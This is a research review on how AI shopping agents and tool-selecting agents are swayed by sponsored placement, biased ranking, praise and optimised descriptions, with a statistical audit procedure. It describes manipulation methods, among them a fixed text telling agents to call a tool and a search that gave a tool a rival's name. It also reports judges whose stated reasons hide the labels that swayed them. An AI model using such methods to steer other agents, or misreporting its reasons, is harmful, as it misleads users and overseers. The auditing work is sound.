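A clear preference protects the user only among the products that the agent compares. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces where the agent has to search for products itself. Each request sets requirements and preferences that exactly one product meets best, such as the lightest laptop with the longest battery life under a certain price. The agent shops in two versions of each marketplace, with the same products and prices. One version is neutral, and the other favours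 certain worse products through eight common practices, including sponsored placements, biased ranking, badges, claims of scarcity, and extra costs that appear only late in the purchase.

Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the other. The strongest of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. None of the eight practices involves misstating a fact about a product, and the agent could always find the true price before paying.

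Changes to product placement worsened agents' choices the most. Li and colleagues tried each practice alone with GPT-5.6 Sol in the general store, where it otherwise always bought the best product. Sponsored places reduced its success rate to 63.3%, biased ranking to 75.0% and late costs to 83.3%. The other five practices, which include badges, discounts and claims of popularity or scarcity, each reduced it by between 1.7 and 10 percentage points. In another test, they moved one worse product to a sponsored place near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

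In many of the failures, the agent compared only a few visible products before buying one that met the requirements. In a larger store with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort found the best product in 90% of attempts in the neutral version. In the other version, it failed all 50 attempts and never got past the first page.

In the smaller store, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 51.7% to 90.0%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product there at low effort, so newer models are harder to steer. But even a capable model can fail completely when the platform buries the best option deeply enough, as happened in the large store.

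Li and colleagues designed a stress test, so the 17.3% does not estimate how often agents fail in real shops. All eight practices worked against the user at once, and the favoured products never included the best one, whereas a real platform may often promote something good. The score also treats choosing the second-best laptop as a failure, the same as choosing the worst.

### When users lose

Cues mostly decide close choices, where little is at stake, so a user loses a lot only when the agent fails to see or weigh the difference between the options. This can happen when a number is in another unit, a cost appears on a later page, or the better product is on page 40. It can also happen when the difference concerns something the user cares about but never mentioned.

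Users are also more likely to notice some losses than others. If the chosen tool rejects a newsletter with 120 recipients, the agent gets an error message and can try the other tool. An agent that pays 13% too much for headphones that work well gets no such message. A seller who wants to keep profiting from a cue will therefore do better with a slightly worse offer, which gives users little reason to complain, than with a useless one.

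## How much does deliberate optimisation add, and what happens when rivals do it too?

Most of the experiments so far added a fixed cue, such as a line of praise, and counted how often the text with the cue won. A seller can also try many versions of a text and keep whichever works best. In tests from 2025 and 2026, this search beat a single attempt by the same writer, but a good rewrite or a fixed promotional text often did about as well as the search. The gains shrink as rivals edit their own texts, and sellers who don't edit are chosen less often.

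### Fifteen methods on the same lists

Nimase and colleagues built GEO-Bench to compare 15 ways of editing a description so that a language model ranks it higher. Earlier studies had each used their own products, prompts and measures, which made their results hard to compare. GEO-Bench has 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and each of the 729 items takes a turn as the target. Only the target's description changes. The model ranks each list in ten random orders, with and without the edit, and the target's median place counts. If that place is $r_b$ before the edit and $r_a$ after it, in a list of $L$ items, the normalised rank gain is

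$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_b - r_a}{L - 1}$$

Gain is 1 when a target climbs from last place to first and 0 when it stays in place. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is a climb of 0.9 places.

The table shows the results for the main ranker, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

| Edit | Average gain | Targets in first place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9% |
| Search with feedback from the ranker | 0.179 | 32% |
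| Rewrite that combines several styles | 0.125 | 31% |
| Rewrite with quotations | 0.105 | 23% |
| Rewrite with citations | 0.098 | 20% |
| Rewrite with statistics | 0.090 | 18% |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.083 | 18% |
| One persuasive addition, without feedback | 0.053 | 15% |
| Text optimised on the ranker's weights | 0.013 to 0.031 | 10% to 17% |

In the search, one model proposes additions to the description, the ranker shows how well each one does, and the model develops the most successful ones further. This took 74 rankings per target on average. When the same 8B model wrote one addition without feedback, it gained only 0.053, so about 70% of the search's gain came from the feedback. Without feedback, a model nearly twice its size and GPT-4o-mini both gained no more than it did, so a seller needs the chance to test additions more than it needs a better model.

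However, search has no clear lead over the best rewrite, which needs only one request to a model and no access to the ranker. The difference is 0.054 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.096), but it isn't significant after correcting for the many pairs of methods compared. The two methods put almost the same share of targets in first place.

This comparison does not isolate the value of searching, because the search could only add a passage, while the rewrites could change the whole description. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanity's Last Choice* that a higher score in such comparisons may come from a better method or merely from more freedom to edit. A seller who searched among complete rewrites might gain more than with either method tested here.

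The methods with the most access to the ranker produced the weakest edits. They use a copy of the ranker to compute how each change of wording would affect its output, and one of them produces garbled text. They optimised their edits using a different prompt from the one in the test, as a seller who doesn't know the platform's prompt would have to, and most of their gains disappeared under the test prompt. A seller who knew the prompt might do much better, but the benchmark doesn't test that case.

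All these gains are averages over very different lists. The search gained 0.32 on one collection of products, while no method gained more than 0.07 on another. The script that formats the lists and scores the results can also change a measured gain by a factor of five.

### Does an edit work on other rankers?

Sellers rarely know which model will rank their product, so Nimase and colleagues gave the same edited texts to three other language models and a cross-encoder, an older type of ranker that scores each text against the request without comparing it to the others.

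| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o-mini | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with feedback | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.129 |
| Combined rewrite | 0.125 | 0.279 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Quotations | 0.105 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.071 | −0.103 |
| Citations | 0.098 | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.149 | 0.106 | 0.048 | −0.029 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.051 |

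The text that the search found with Llama also worked on the other models, so a seller could practise on a free model before trying a paid one. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence, but the search still kept about half its gain there. The methods ranked in a similar order of effectiveness on any two of the language models, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. Mistral was a partial exception, because the combined rewrite did much better there than the search.

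The cross-encoder agrees much less with the language models. Adding quotations raised the product's rank with all four language models but lowered it with the cross-encoder. If a platform uses a cross-encoder to draw up a shortlist for a language model to rank, adding quotations could keep a product off the shortlist, even if they would have helped it in the final ranking.

All four language models date from 2024. Their age matters most for the results on citations and quotations, because the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested in October 2026 penalise invented ones. A seller who followed the table above could therefore drop in a current model's ranking. But those judges compared two answers rather than ranking a list of products, so current rankers may react differently.

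### One rewrite in a shop

Allouah and colleagues tested the effect of a seller rewriting a listing just once. They first recorded which of eight products an agent bought in 200 trials, with the positions shuffled each time. Then they picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They gave a second model, acting for the seller, the page and every product's share of the sales, and told it to rewrite the chosen product's description without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The agent then shopped on the same 200 pages with the new description.

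The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. With eight products on the page, the average share is 12.5%, so these are large gains for a few changed words. But the share did not change significantly in three quarters of the combinations of shopper and product type. In the other quarter it rose by 9.0 to 23.6 points, with the largest gain for a phone cover when Gemini was the shopper.

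If the averages weight each product type equally, those six cases account for about 90% of the total gain. The typical seller in this test gained nothing measurable from the rewrite, but a few gained a lot. Some of the largest gains are probably partly due to chance, as the most extreme results of any experiment are.

Because the seller's model could not invent features, a rewrite may have won by making a real advantage easier to notice, which would not be a bias in the shopper. Allouah and colleagues did not separate this effect from mere persuasion.

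### Ten rounds of edits to a tool

Tool providers are well placed to search for wording that agents favour, because a platform may tell them how often agents call their tool. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave a model this information and let it revise a tool's name and description over ten rounds. As in Blankenstein and colleagues' experiment, the agent chose among five real services that could all do the job, but here they appeared in random order. An even split would give each tool 20% of the calls.

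The table compares the best result from the ten rounds with the result Sneh and colleagues got by adding a fixed text to each description. This text combined praise, claims that the tool was popular and maintained, a famous company's name and an instruction to call the tool.

| Agent | Original | After up to ten rounds | With the fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 74% | 76% |
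| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 46% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 38% |

Searching raised the tool's share with every agent, but the fixed text did better with five of the six. The comparison was unfair to the search, which had to keep its descriptions realistic, while the fixed text gave the agent a direct order. Still, a provider willing to be that blunt doesn't need to search. The search's figures are also slightly inflated, because they come from the best of several rounds, measured on the same requests that guided the search.

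Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. Later rounds helped mainly with DeepSeek, adding up to 20 points. When the writing model knew neither the users' requests nor the rival tools, the edited tool still got about 60% of the calls, compared with about 80% when the model knew both. A provider can thus get most of the benefit with little information and a few attempts.

How well an edit works on another agent depends mostly on that agent. DeepSeek chose the edited tools around 60% of the time whichever model had written the text, while Gemini and Llama chose them 20 to 40% of the time in most cases.

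Unlike most earlier experiments, this one also let the provider change the tool's name. Sneh and colleagues found that names strongly influence the choice of tool, and that two identical tools whose names ended in 1 and 2 received very different numbers of calls. This supports the suspicion that numbered names contributed to the large gap between the identical tools in Faghih and colleagues' experiment.

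An automated search can also find solutions its owner did not intend. When the Gemini model failed to raise its tool's share by other means, it sometimes gave the tool a competitor's name. The system rejected these duplicate names, but a registry without that rule would have let one tool pass for another. The provider of a malicious tool could use the same kind of optimisation to get agents to call it.

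When one of five equally suitable tools takes 82% of the calls, the other four share at most 18%, an average of less than 5% each. If users pay per call, the providers of those four lose most of their income even though their tools are no worse than before. But Sneh and colleagues edited only one tool at a time, and in a real market the losing providers would have a strong reason to respond.

### When everyone edits

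*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when several authors rewrite their documents at once. A language model received up to ten documents and either recommended products or answered a question, citing the documents it used. The study measured how much earlier the model cited a document after its author rewrote it. The tests used more than 1,900 requests across six domains, including shop products, books, news and debates.

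Rewriting a document helped little even when no rivals rewrote theirs. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, only 3 of 54 combinations of a rewriting method and a domain brought a significant improvement, and the largest average gain was 0.36 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no combination brought a significant improvement, and most rewrites of shop products moved them down by 0.3 to 0.8 places. In the debates, adding statistics lowered documents by 0.8 places with both models.

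These results are less favourable to rewriting than those of GEO-Bench, although both studies tested many of the same styles with GPT-4o-mini. In a list of ten, the combined rewrite's gain in GEO-Bench would be about 0.7 places, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for products in C-SEO Bench. The studies used different requests, instructions to the model and scoring methods, and neither shows which of these explains the gap. In both studies, a typical rewrite moves a product by less than one place with this model.

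The document's place in the prompt had a much larger effect. Putting a shop product first in GPT-4o-mini's prompt moved its citation up by 2.8 places on average, and the gain in the other domains was between 0.7 and 1.9. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary search engine optimisation, which tries to get a page retrieved near the top, remains more valuable than writing for the language model. The comparison is a little unfair, since authors can edit their own documents but can only hope to have them placed first.

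As more authors adopted the same rewriting method, the average gain per author fell steadily, reaching about zero when all of them used it. Part of this follows from arithmetic. If a model ranks every document, one document can only move up when another moves down. Let $\alpha$ be the share of authors who edit, $g_E$ their average gain in places and $g_N$ the average gain of the others. Then

$$\alpha\, g_E + (1 - \alpha)\, g_N = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_N = -\frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}\, g_E$$

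When everyone edits, $\alpha$ is 1 and the average gain must be zero. In Puerto and colleagues' product tests, the model listed only five of ten products, so the equation is only approximate there.

The same equation explains why sellers keep editing after the gains have nearly gone. If nine of ten sellers edit and each gains only 0.1 places, the tenth loses 0.9 places. Editing now barely improves a seller's rank, but it still prevents a much larger drop. Each seller who edits pays for the rewriting, yet the ten together gain nothing in rank.

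### Writing with the rivals in view

If a popular edit loses its value, an author can look for one that competitors haven't used. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, trained a model to do this. The work comes from the bank Capital One, which suggests that interest goes beyond universities and marketing agencies.

The method combines 15 rewriting styles, such as shortening the text, adding statistics or listing pros and cons. Each can be on or off, giving $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ combinations. For each training page, a search program tried up to 50 combinations and recorded how much of the final answer was credited to the page. A small model then learned from these results to suggest a combination based on the request and all five competing pages, without further feedback from the answering model.

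The table shows a page's share of the answer, with earlier sentences weighted more heavily. The second column is an average over cases where from zero to all four rivals had also rewritten their pages. The last column is a language model's score for how faithful the rewritten page is to the original.

| Treatment of the page | Share, no rivals edited | Share, average over all cases | Faithfulness |
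|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20.0% | 18.0% | 8.3 |
| Shortened | 23.4% | 21.1% | 8.0 |
| Quotations added | 22.0% | 19.6% | 5.1 |
| AgenticGEO, an earlier automatic method | 28.0% | 25.2% | 6.7 |
| Edited with the rivals in view | 32.6% | 29.9% | 4.9 |

The new method has a large advantage over any single style, which supports the idea that optimisation adds more when it can choose among complete rewrites. It also held up best under competition, with its share falling by 11% as the number of editing rivals rose from none to four. When all four rivals edited, a page rewritten in only one style had a smaller share than an unchanged page has when nobody edits.

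The winning pages were also the least faithful to their originals. Sourirajan and colleagues argue that the faithfulness score penalises any new material, including true and useful additions, and their instructions forbade made-up quotations and sources. The point about the score is fair, but nobody checked how much of the new material was true. Honest authors can also benefit, because shortening a page produced about a quarter of the full gain and hardly affected faithfulness.

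Their test favours the new method because the rivals chose their edits by fixed rules and did not react to what it did. If all five authors used the method, the equation above would apply to them too, and their average share would again be 20%.

### Twenty rounds of adaptation

Even if sellers' edits cancel each other out, users could end up with a worse ranking. Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. For example, if good pages tend to have clear headings, a ranker may learn to favour headings, and people with poor pages will then add them.

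*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this process for 20 rounds, with pages from the six domains of C-SEO Bench. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the pages, and a simple statistical model identified the five features, out of 25, that best distinguished the top tenth from the rest. The features included length, headings, numbers and how closely the text matched the request. GPT-5.4-mini then rewrote about 29% of the other pages to resemble the top tenth, with instructions to preserve the facts. Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the pages' accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

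Gao and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a page's resemblance to the winners and its quality. This correlation would be 1 if closer resemblance always meant higher quality. It fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. The control in the table repeats the rewriting with randomly chosen features as the target.

| Domain | Start | After 20 rounds | Change | Change in the control |
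|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop products | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debates | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The correlation was weak from the beginning, so the winners' features were never strong evidence of quality. Repeated adaptation then made them roughly half as informative. The much smaller changes in the control suggest that copying the winners caused this, rather than rewriting in itself.

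Those features became a less reliable guide to quality, so readers can infer less from the style of a page near the top. The pages themselves did not get worse. Their quality hardly changed in several domains and rose for shop products. They also did not become much more alike, although the H in CHASE stands for homogenization.

Another possible explanation is that small differences in resemblance become less informative once many pages resemble the winners. But the top pages became easier to tell apart from the rest in every domain, which is evidence against this. The 25 features may also leave out something that affects both rank and quality, a possibility Gao and colleagues raise.

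The simulation is simpler than a real market. The simulated authors see clearly what wins, which speeds up adaptation, but they never plan ahead or respond to particular rivals. The ranker also stays the same for all 20 rounds, whereas a real platform could update it once the old signals stop being useful. Of 3,472 rewrites checked, 3.4% also contained invented content, although the instructions forbade it.

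### What is documented outside the laboratory

None of these experiments shows what sellers and authors actually do, but Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) offer an estimate in *GEO-Flag*. They trained a program to recognise pages optimised for language models and applied it to 10,095 web pages that Google Search, or Google's Gemini when it searched the web, had returned for 1,000 requests from real users.

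The program flagged 8.9% of the pages. The share was 8.1% for ordinary search and 9.1% for Gemini. Among pages that state when they were last changed, the share rose from 7.0% for 2024 to 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

Chu and colleagues call these figures estimates, since nobody knows the true history of the pages. How far off they might be depends on the program's errors in the test, where the history was known. The published scores imply that it caught about 92% of the optimised pages. It wrongly flagged 14 of 120 pages that a language model had written without optimising them (12%), but only 2 of 240 that people had written, some of which a model had polished (1%). If $t$ is the share of optimised pages that it catches and $f$ the share of other pages that it flags by mistake, the true share of optimised pages is

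$$p = \frac{\text{flagged} - f}{t - f}$$

If models wrote a third of the pages on the web, as in the test, $f$ would be 4.4% and $p$ about 5%. If people wrote all of them, $p$ would be about 9%. If models wrote nearly all of them, mistakes alone could explain the whole 8.9%.

The same problem affects the trend. More pages now come from language models, and the program wrongly flags those pages more often than others, so the flagged share would rise even if nobody optimised anything. But such mistakes alone are unlikely to raise it to 16.4%, since the program wrongly flagged only about 12% of model-written pages in the test. Some pages were therefore probably optimised in 2026, although 120 test pages are a small sample and real pages may differ from them.

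Chu and colleagues also rated 69% of 6,663 citations on the flagged pages as hard to verify, either because the source has little editorial control or because readers can't easily inspect it. They did not rate the citations on other pages, so the figure doesn't show that optimised pages have worse sources than the rest of the web.

These data also don't show whether optimising worked. If it gave a page a large advantage with Gemini, flagged pages should be much more common in Gemini's results than in ordinary search, but they were only one percentage point more common. That comparison is crude, because it covers which pages Gemini retrieved and not how prominently its answers used them. A 2024 experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues, which Nimase and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. Text found through a search run offline also raised products' rankings in public conversational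 search engines. But that text consisted of instructions to the model, so the experiment is limited evidence about ordinary marketing.

For tools, the evidence of deliberate use in practice is thinner still. Some of the 50 real services in Blankenstein and colleagues' study had promotional words in their descriptions, but such words were common in advertising long before agents existed. Sneh and colleagues wrote their optimised descriptions themselves, so their results show what providers could do, not how many have done it. Deliberate use would also be hard to prove from outside. Businesses have always tried different wordings and kept what worked, and a provider who keeps whichever of two descriptions gets more calls may never know that it works by exploiting a bias.

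## How is the robustness of a choice audited?

Anyone with access to a model can measure whether it has a bias, though an outsider can rarely prove that a seller exploits that bias on purpose. An audit gives the model the same choice with and without a cue and counts how often the outcome changes. The choice is robust to that cue if the outcome changes hardly more often when the cue is added than when the same prompt is sent again. The result holds only for the model, kind of choice and presentation tested, so a company has to audit its own system and can't rely on a study of the same model.

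### The procedure

The same steps work for judges, rankers and agents.

1. Write down what the model has to choose and what counts as fit, before seeing any results. An auditor who does this afterwards can excuse almost any cue as a good reason. If a model decides which choices were right, people should check a sample of its decisions. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, checked 200 such decisions by hand and agreed with 186.
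2. Build pairs of prompts that differ in one cue. If the praised description is also longer, the praise or the length could explain the result. Names can matter too, so Wang prepared two names for each pair of tools and gave the edited tool the first name in half of the cases.
3. Show each option in every place. Two options need two prompts. Five options have 120 possible orders, but five rotations of one list are enough to put each option in each place once. Rotations mostly keep the same neighbours together, which could matter, but Blankenstein and colleagues got very similar results with random orders.
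4. Send every prompt at least twice without the cue. This shows how often the choice changes by chance, which the auditor needs for the excess. The temperature should be the one that the real system uses.
5. Put each cue on the better option in one prompt and on the worse option in another. A model that punishes a cue makes new mistakes only when the better option carries it.
6. Include tasks with one plainly best option. A model that misses it without any cue may not understand the task, and then its reaction to cues means little. Wang also repeated two edits that had worked very well in an earlier study, to make sure that the new set-up could detect an effect at all.
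7. Test the cues singly and together. Single cues show what causes an effect, and combinations show what a seller could achieve.
8. Hold back some kinds of task until the analysis is final. Wang opened the held-out applications only after a check had confirmed that nobody had altered the analysis script.
9. Repeat the audit whenever the model, the prompt or the page layout changes. An update can reverse a preference, as one did with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

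New tools may join a registry every day, and a full audit each time would be expensive. Yeon and colleagues suggest a quick check that compares the shortlists for a fixed set of requests before and after an addition. Only a large difference triggers the full audit. This check doesn't involve the model that makes the final choice, so a model update still requires a new audit.

### A worked audit

All the counts in this example are invented. A company's agent chooses between two translation tools, A and B, and the company wants to know whether praise can win that choice. It writes 200 requests that both tools can handle equally well and lists the tools in both orders for each request, which makes 400 prompts. The company sends all the prompts twice unchanged and once with a line of praise in A's description. It decides beforehand that an effect below 5 points is too small to matter.

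| Round | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | A chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 130 of 200 | 62 of 200 | 192 of 400 (48%) |
| Plain, repeated | 128 of 200 | 64 of 200 | 192 of 400 (48%) |
| Praise on A | 176 of 200 | 124 of 200 | 300 of 400 (75%) |

The effect of the praise is the difference between the two overall shares, 75% − 48% = 27 points. The position gap is the difference between A's share in first place and its share in second place:

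$$\text{position gap} = \frac{130}{200} - \frac{62}{200} = 65\% - 31\% = 34 \text{ points}$$

Praise raises A's share in second place to 62%, so it is worth almost as much to A's provider as moving to first place.

Suppose that 24 choices (6%) changed when the company repeated the prompts and 124 (31%) changed when it added the praise, an excess of 25 percentage points. Suppose also that 116 of the 124 changes went to A and 8 went away from it. A's provider can therefore use the praise to win choices, and the agent isn't just reacting to any change in the text.

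None of this harms users so far, because both tools can do the job. The company therefore writes another 100 requests with files that are too large for A. Without praise, the agent picks A in 12 of 200 prompts. Praising A raises this to 46, which increases the failure rate by 17 percentage points. When the same praise is given to B instead, the agent picks A in 10. Praise can thus lead the agent to pick an inadequate tool, but praising the adequate tool doesn't make the agent pick it less often.

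### How certain is the result?

With 200 other requests, the effect would not have been exactly 27 points. The bootstrap estimates how much it might vary. It draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the effect. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Each draw has to take a request with all its prompts, because answers to the same request tend to be alike and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Nimase and colleagues tested every product in each of their lists, so they drew whole lists.

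The following counts are enough to approximate the interval for the invented audit by hand. Each request appears in two orders, so A can gain or lose at most two choices per request.

| Change in A's choices when praised | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 30 | 56 | 106 | 8 |

The average change is 108 choices over 400 prompts, or 27 points. The effect per request has a standard deviation of 39.6 points, so the standard error is

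$$\text{SE} = \frac{39.6}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

and the interval is about 27 ± 1.96 × 2.8, or 21.5 to 32.5 points. Even its lower end is far above the 5 points that the company chose as the smallest effect that matters.

A permutation test answers a narrower question, whether chance alone could have produced the excess. If the praise had no effect, a prompt with praise would be just another repetition of the plain prompt. It would then make no difference which of the two answers the auditor counted as the repetition. Lukassen and colleagues therefore swap these roles at random within each item, 10,000 times, and recalculate the excess each time. If $b$ of these shuffles produce an excess at least as large as the real one, in either direction, then

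$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + 10{,}000}$$

In the invented audit, practically no shuffle would reach 25 points, so $p$ would be about 0.0001. This rules out chance, but only the interval shows whether the effect is large enough to matter. With enough prompts, an effect of half a point could have an equally low $p$.

### How many tasks are enough?

For a single share $p$ measured on $n$ independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

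$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is widest near 50%, where it is about ±7 points with 200 tasks and about ±3 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Repeating the same tasks helps much less. If an auditor sends 50 tasks four times each and the model always gives the same answer to a given task, the 200 answers contain no more information than 50, and the margin is still ±14 points.

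An audit may find no effect because it was too small to detect one. The smallest effect it would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 times the standard error. (The factor is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% detection rate.) In the invented audit, the smallest effect of praise that would be detected this often is about 8 points.

The bootstrap fails when all the answers are the same. If an agent never makes a mistake in 40 tasks, every draw from those tasks also contains no mistakes, and the interval has no width. The binomial distribution gives a better answer. An agent with a true error rate $u$ makes no mistake in $n$ independent tasks with probability $(1-u)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives

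$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A record of 40 tasks without a mistake is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. To rule out an error rate above 1%, a company needs about 300 tasks without a mistake.

### Many cues, many false alarms

Suppose an auditor tests 20 cues that have no effect, each at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Two corrections are common, and both start by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.

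The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$ and accepts the first $k$ results. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the accepted results to 5%.

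Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg can give very different results. If five cues had p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, Holm would accept only the first, because 0.015 is above 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Benjamini–Hochberg would accept the first four, because 0.03 is below 0.05 × 4/5 = 0.04.

Holm is better when each finding has consequences, for example when a registry might remove a provider over it. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many cues. Lukassen and colleagues used it for their catalogue of biases. Nimase and colleagues applied Holm to all 276 pairs among the variants they compared, and 160 of the differences remained significant. Neither method corrects for an auditor who tries several analyses and reports the most striking one, so some tasks should be held back until the end.

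### When should the choices be even?

A single position gap can't describe the effect of order when there are more than two options. The total variation from an even split, which Blankenstein and colleagues used for five tools, works for any number of options. With two options, it is half the position gap. In the invented audit, the agent picks the first-listed tool in 67% of the plain prompts, so the total variation by position is 0.17. The total variation by provider is 0.02, since A wins 48% of the choices and B 52%. An auditor who looked only at the providers' shares would therefore think the agent almost perfectly fair.

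An even split is the right standard for positions whenever the auditor has rotated the options, because each option then appears equally often in every position. It is the right standard for providers only if the tools are interchangeable. In the 100 requests with large files, B should win every time, so a perfect agent would score 0.5, the highest value possible with two tools.

Even when the tools are interchangeable, the measure reflects fairness to the providers more than the quality of the choice. An agent that always calls the same one of two equally good tools serves its user as well as one that alternates between them, and its results may be easier to reproduce.

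Total variation also overstates bias in small samples, because it can't be negative and random fluctuations push it up. An agent that chose among five tools completely at random would score about 0.11 on average after 50 choices and 0.04 after 500. Blankenstein and colleagues collected 500 choices per group of tools, and all their models scored far above 0.04 for position. Auditors who collect fewer choices should compare their score with that of a simulated random agent.

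### The same texts, a fifth of the effect

Two careful audits can disagree because they use different programs to format the prompts and score the answers. Nimase and colleagues took product descriptions from StealthRank, a published method for pushing a product up a ranking, along with the gains measured with StealthRank's own script. A gain of 1 means a product climbs from last place to first. The researchers then ranked the same texts with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, but with the script they used for all methods.

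| Collection of lists | StealthRank's own script | Shared script |
|---|---|---|
| Ragroll | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| STSData | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| C-SEO Bench | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| RewriteToRank | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 |

StealthRank's script used a prompt format meant for the older Llama 2, and it listed the products and worded the request differently from the shared script. The shared script also took the median over ten random orders. Nimase and colleagues did not test these differences one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most.

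The figure of 0.25 would be right for a platform that ranked products in exactly that way, but few are likely to. Gains from different scripts are therefore not comparable, and a platform should audit with the prompt it actually uses.

How an auditor averages the results can matter nearly as much. Another method in the same benchmark gained 0.026 when every collection of lists counted equally, but 0.097 when every product counted equally, because it worked best on the largest collection.

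An average can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. In Wang's exploratory trials with two neutral listings, the position gap was +60 points for DeepSeek-V3 and −59 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their average is half a point, which would suggest that order hardly matters, although order decided most of both models' choices. The same can happen within one model: GPT-5.4-nano preferred first place when the tools were identical but second place when the praised tool had too small a limit. An audit should therefore report each model and each kind of task separately before averaging.

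The size of an effect can change with the order of the options even when its direction doesn't. All four kinds of praise together multiplied nano's odds of picking a tool by about 23 overall, but by 5 when the tool came first and by 130 when it came second.

An audit can also miss a problem if it tests cues only one at a time. In Wang's held-out applications, the four kinds of praise had a significant effect only in combination. An auditor who tested each kind alone might have declared both models robust, yet a provider could still have influenced their choices by writing four phrases instead of one.

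### Asking the model is not an audit

It would be much easier to ask the model for its reasons. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether models mention the cues that influence their verdicts when they give reasons. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. They added a line to the prompt stating when each text was written, or by whom, then swapped the two labels and changed nothing else.

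When the first answer was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72% of the pairs. With the dates swapped, it chose the first in 42%, a shift of 30 percentage points. Each row of the table shows the shift towards the text with the label listed first.

| Labels | Texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | Answers | 30 | 16 |
| 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 16 | 4 |
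| Human expert or unknown source | Answers | 18 | – |
| Human or language model | Answers | 4 | 6 |
| Human or language model | Stories | 16 | 22 |

In their explanations, the judges wrote about clarity, fluency or completeness and never mentioned a label as a reason. Someone who read only the explanations would therefore not have noticed a problem.

The smaller shifts could be due to chance, since each comes from 100 pairs and Marioriyad and colleagues give no intervals. A recent date may also be a fair reason to trust an answer to a factual question, though this hardly applies to a story. The prompt asked why the chosen text was better, which invites reasons about its content, and a direct question about the dates might have produced different answers. The explanations are still not good evidence of what drove the choices, because an auditor who doesn't yet know which cue matters can't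 ask about it.

Newer judges sometimes mention a cue, as when Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed a claim of popularity. Even then, only comparing verdicts with and without the claim can show that it had no influence.

Explanations can also change when the verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare two summaries of a document, usually with the same content in different words. The judges saw the summaries without labels, with labels naming the kind of program that wrote each one, with those labels swapped, and with a placebo badge that looked credible but contained no information. The labels changed the explanations considerably, even when the verdict stayed the same. About 43% of these explanations from Mistral 7B used language that matched the label, compared with at most about 10% for three of the other models.

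These models are weak by current standards, and the figures have no uncertainty intervals. The placebo is still useful in any audit that uses labels, because it separates the effect of a label's content from the effect of having a label at all.

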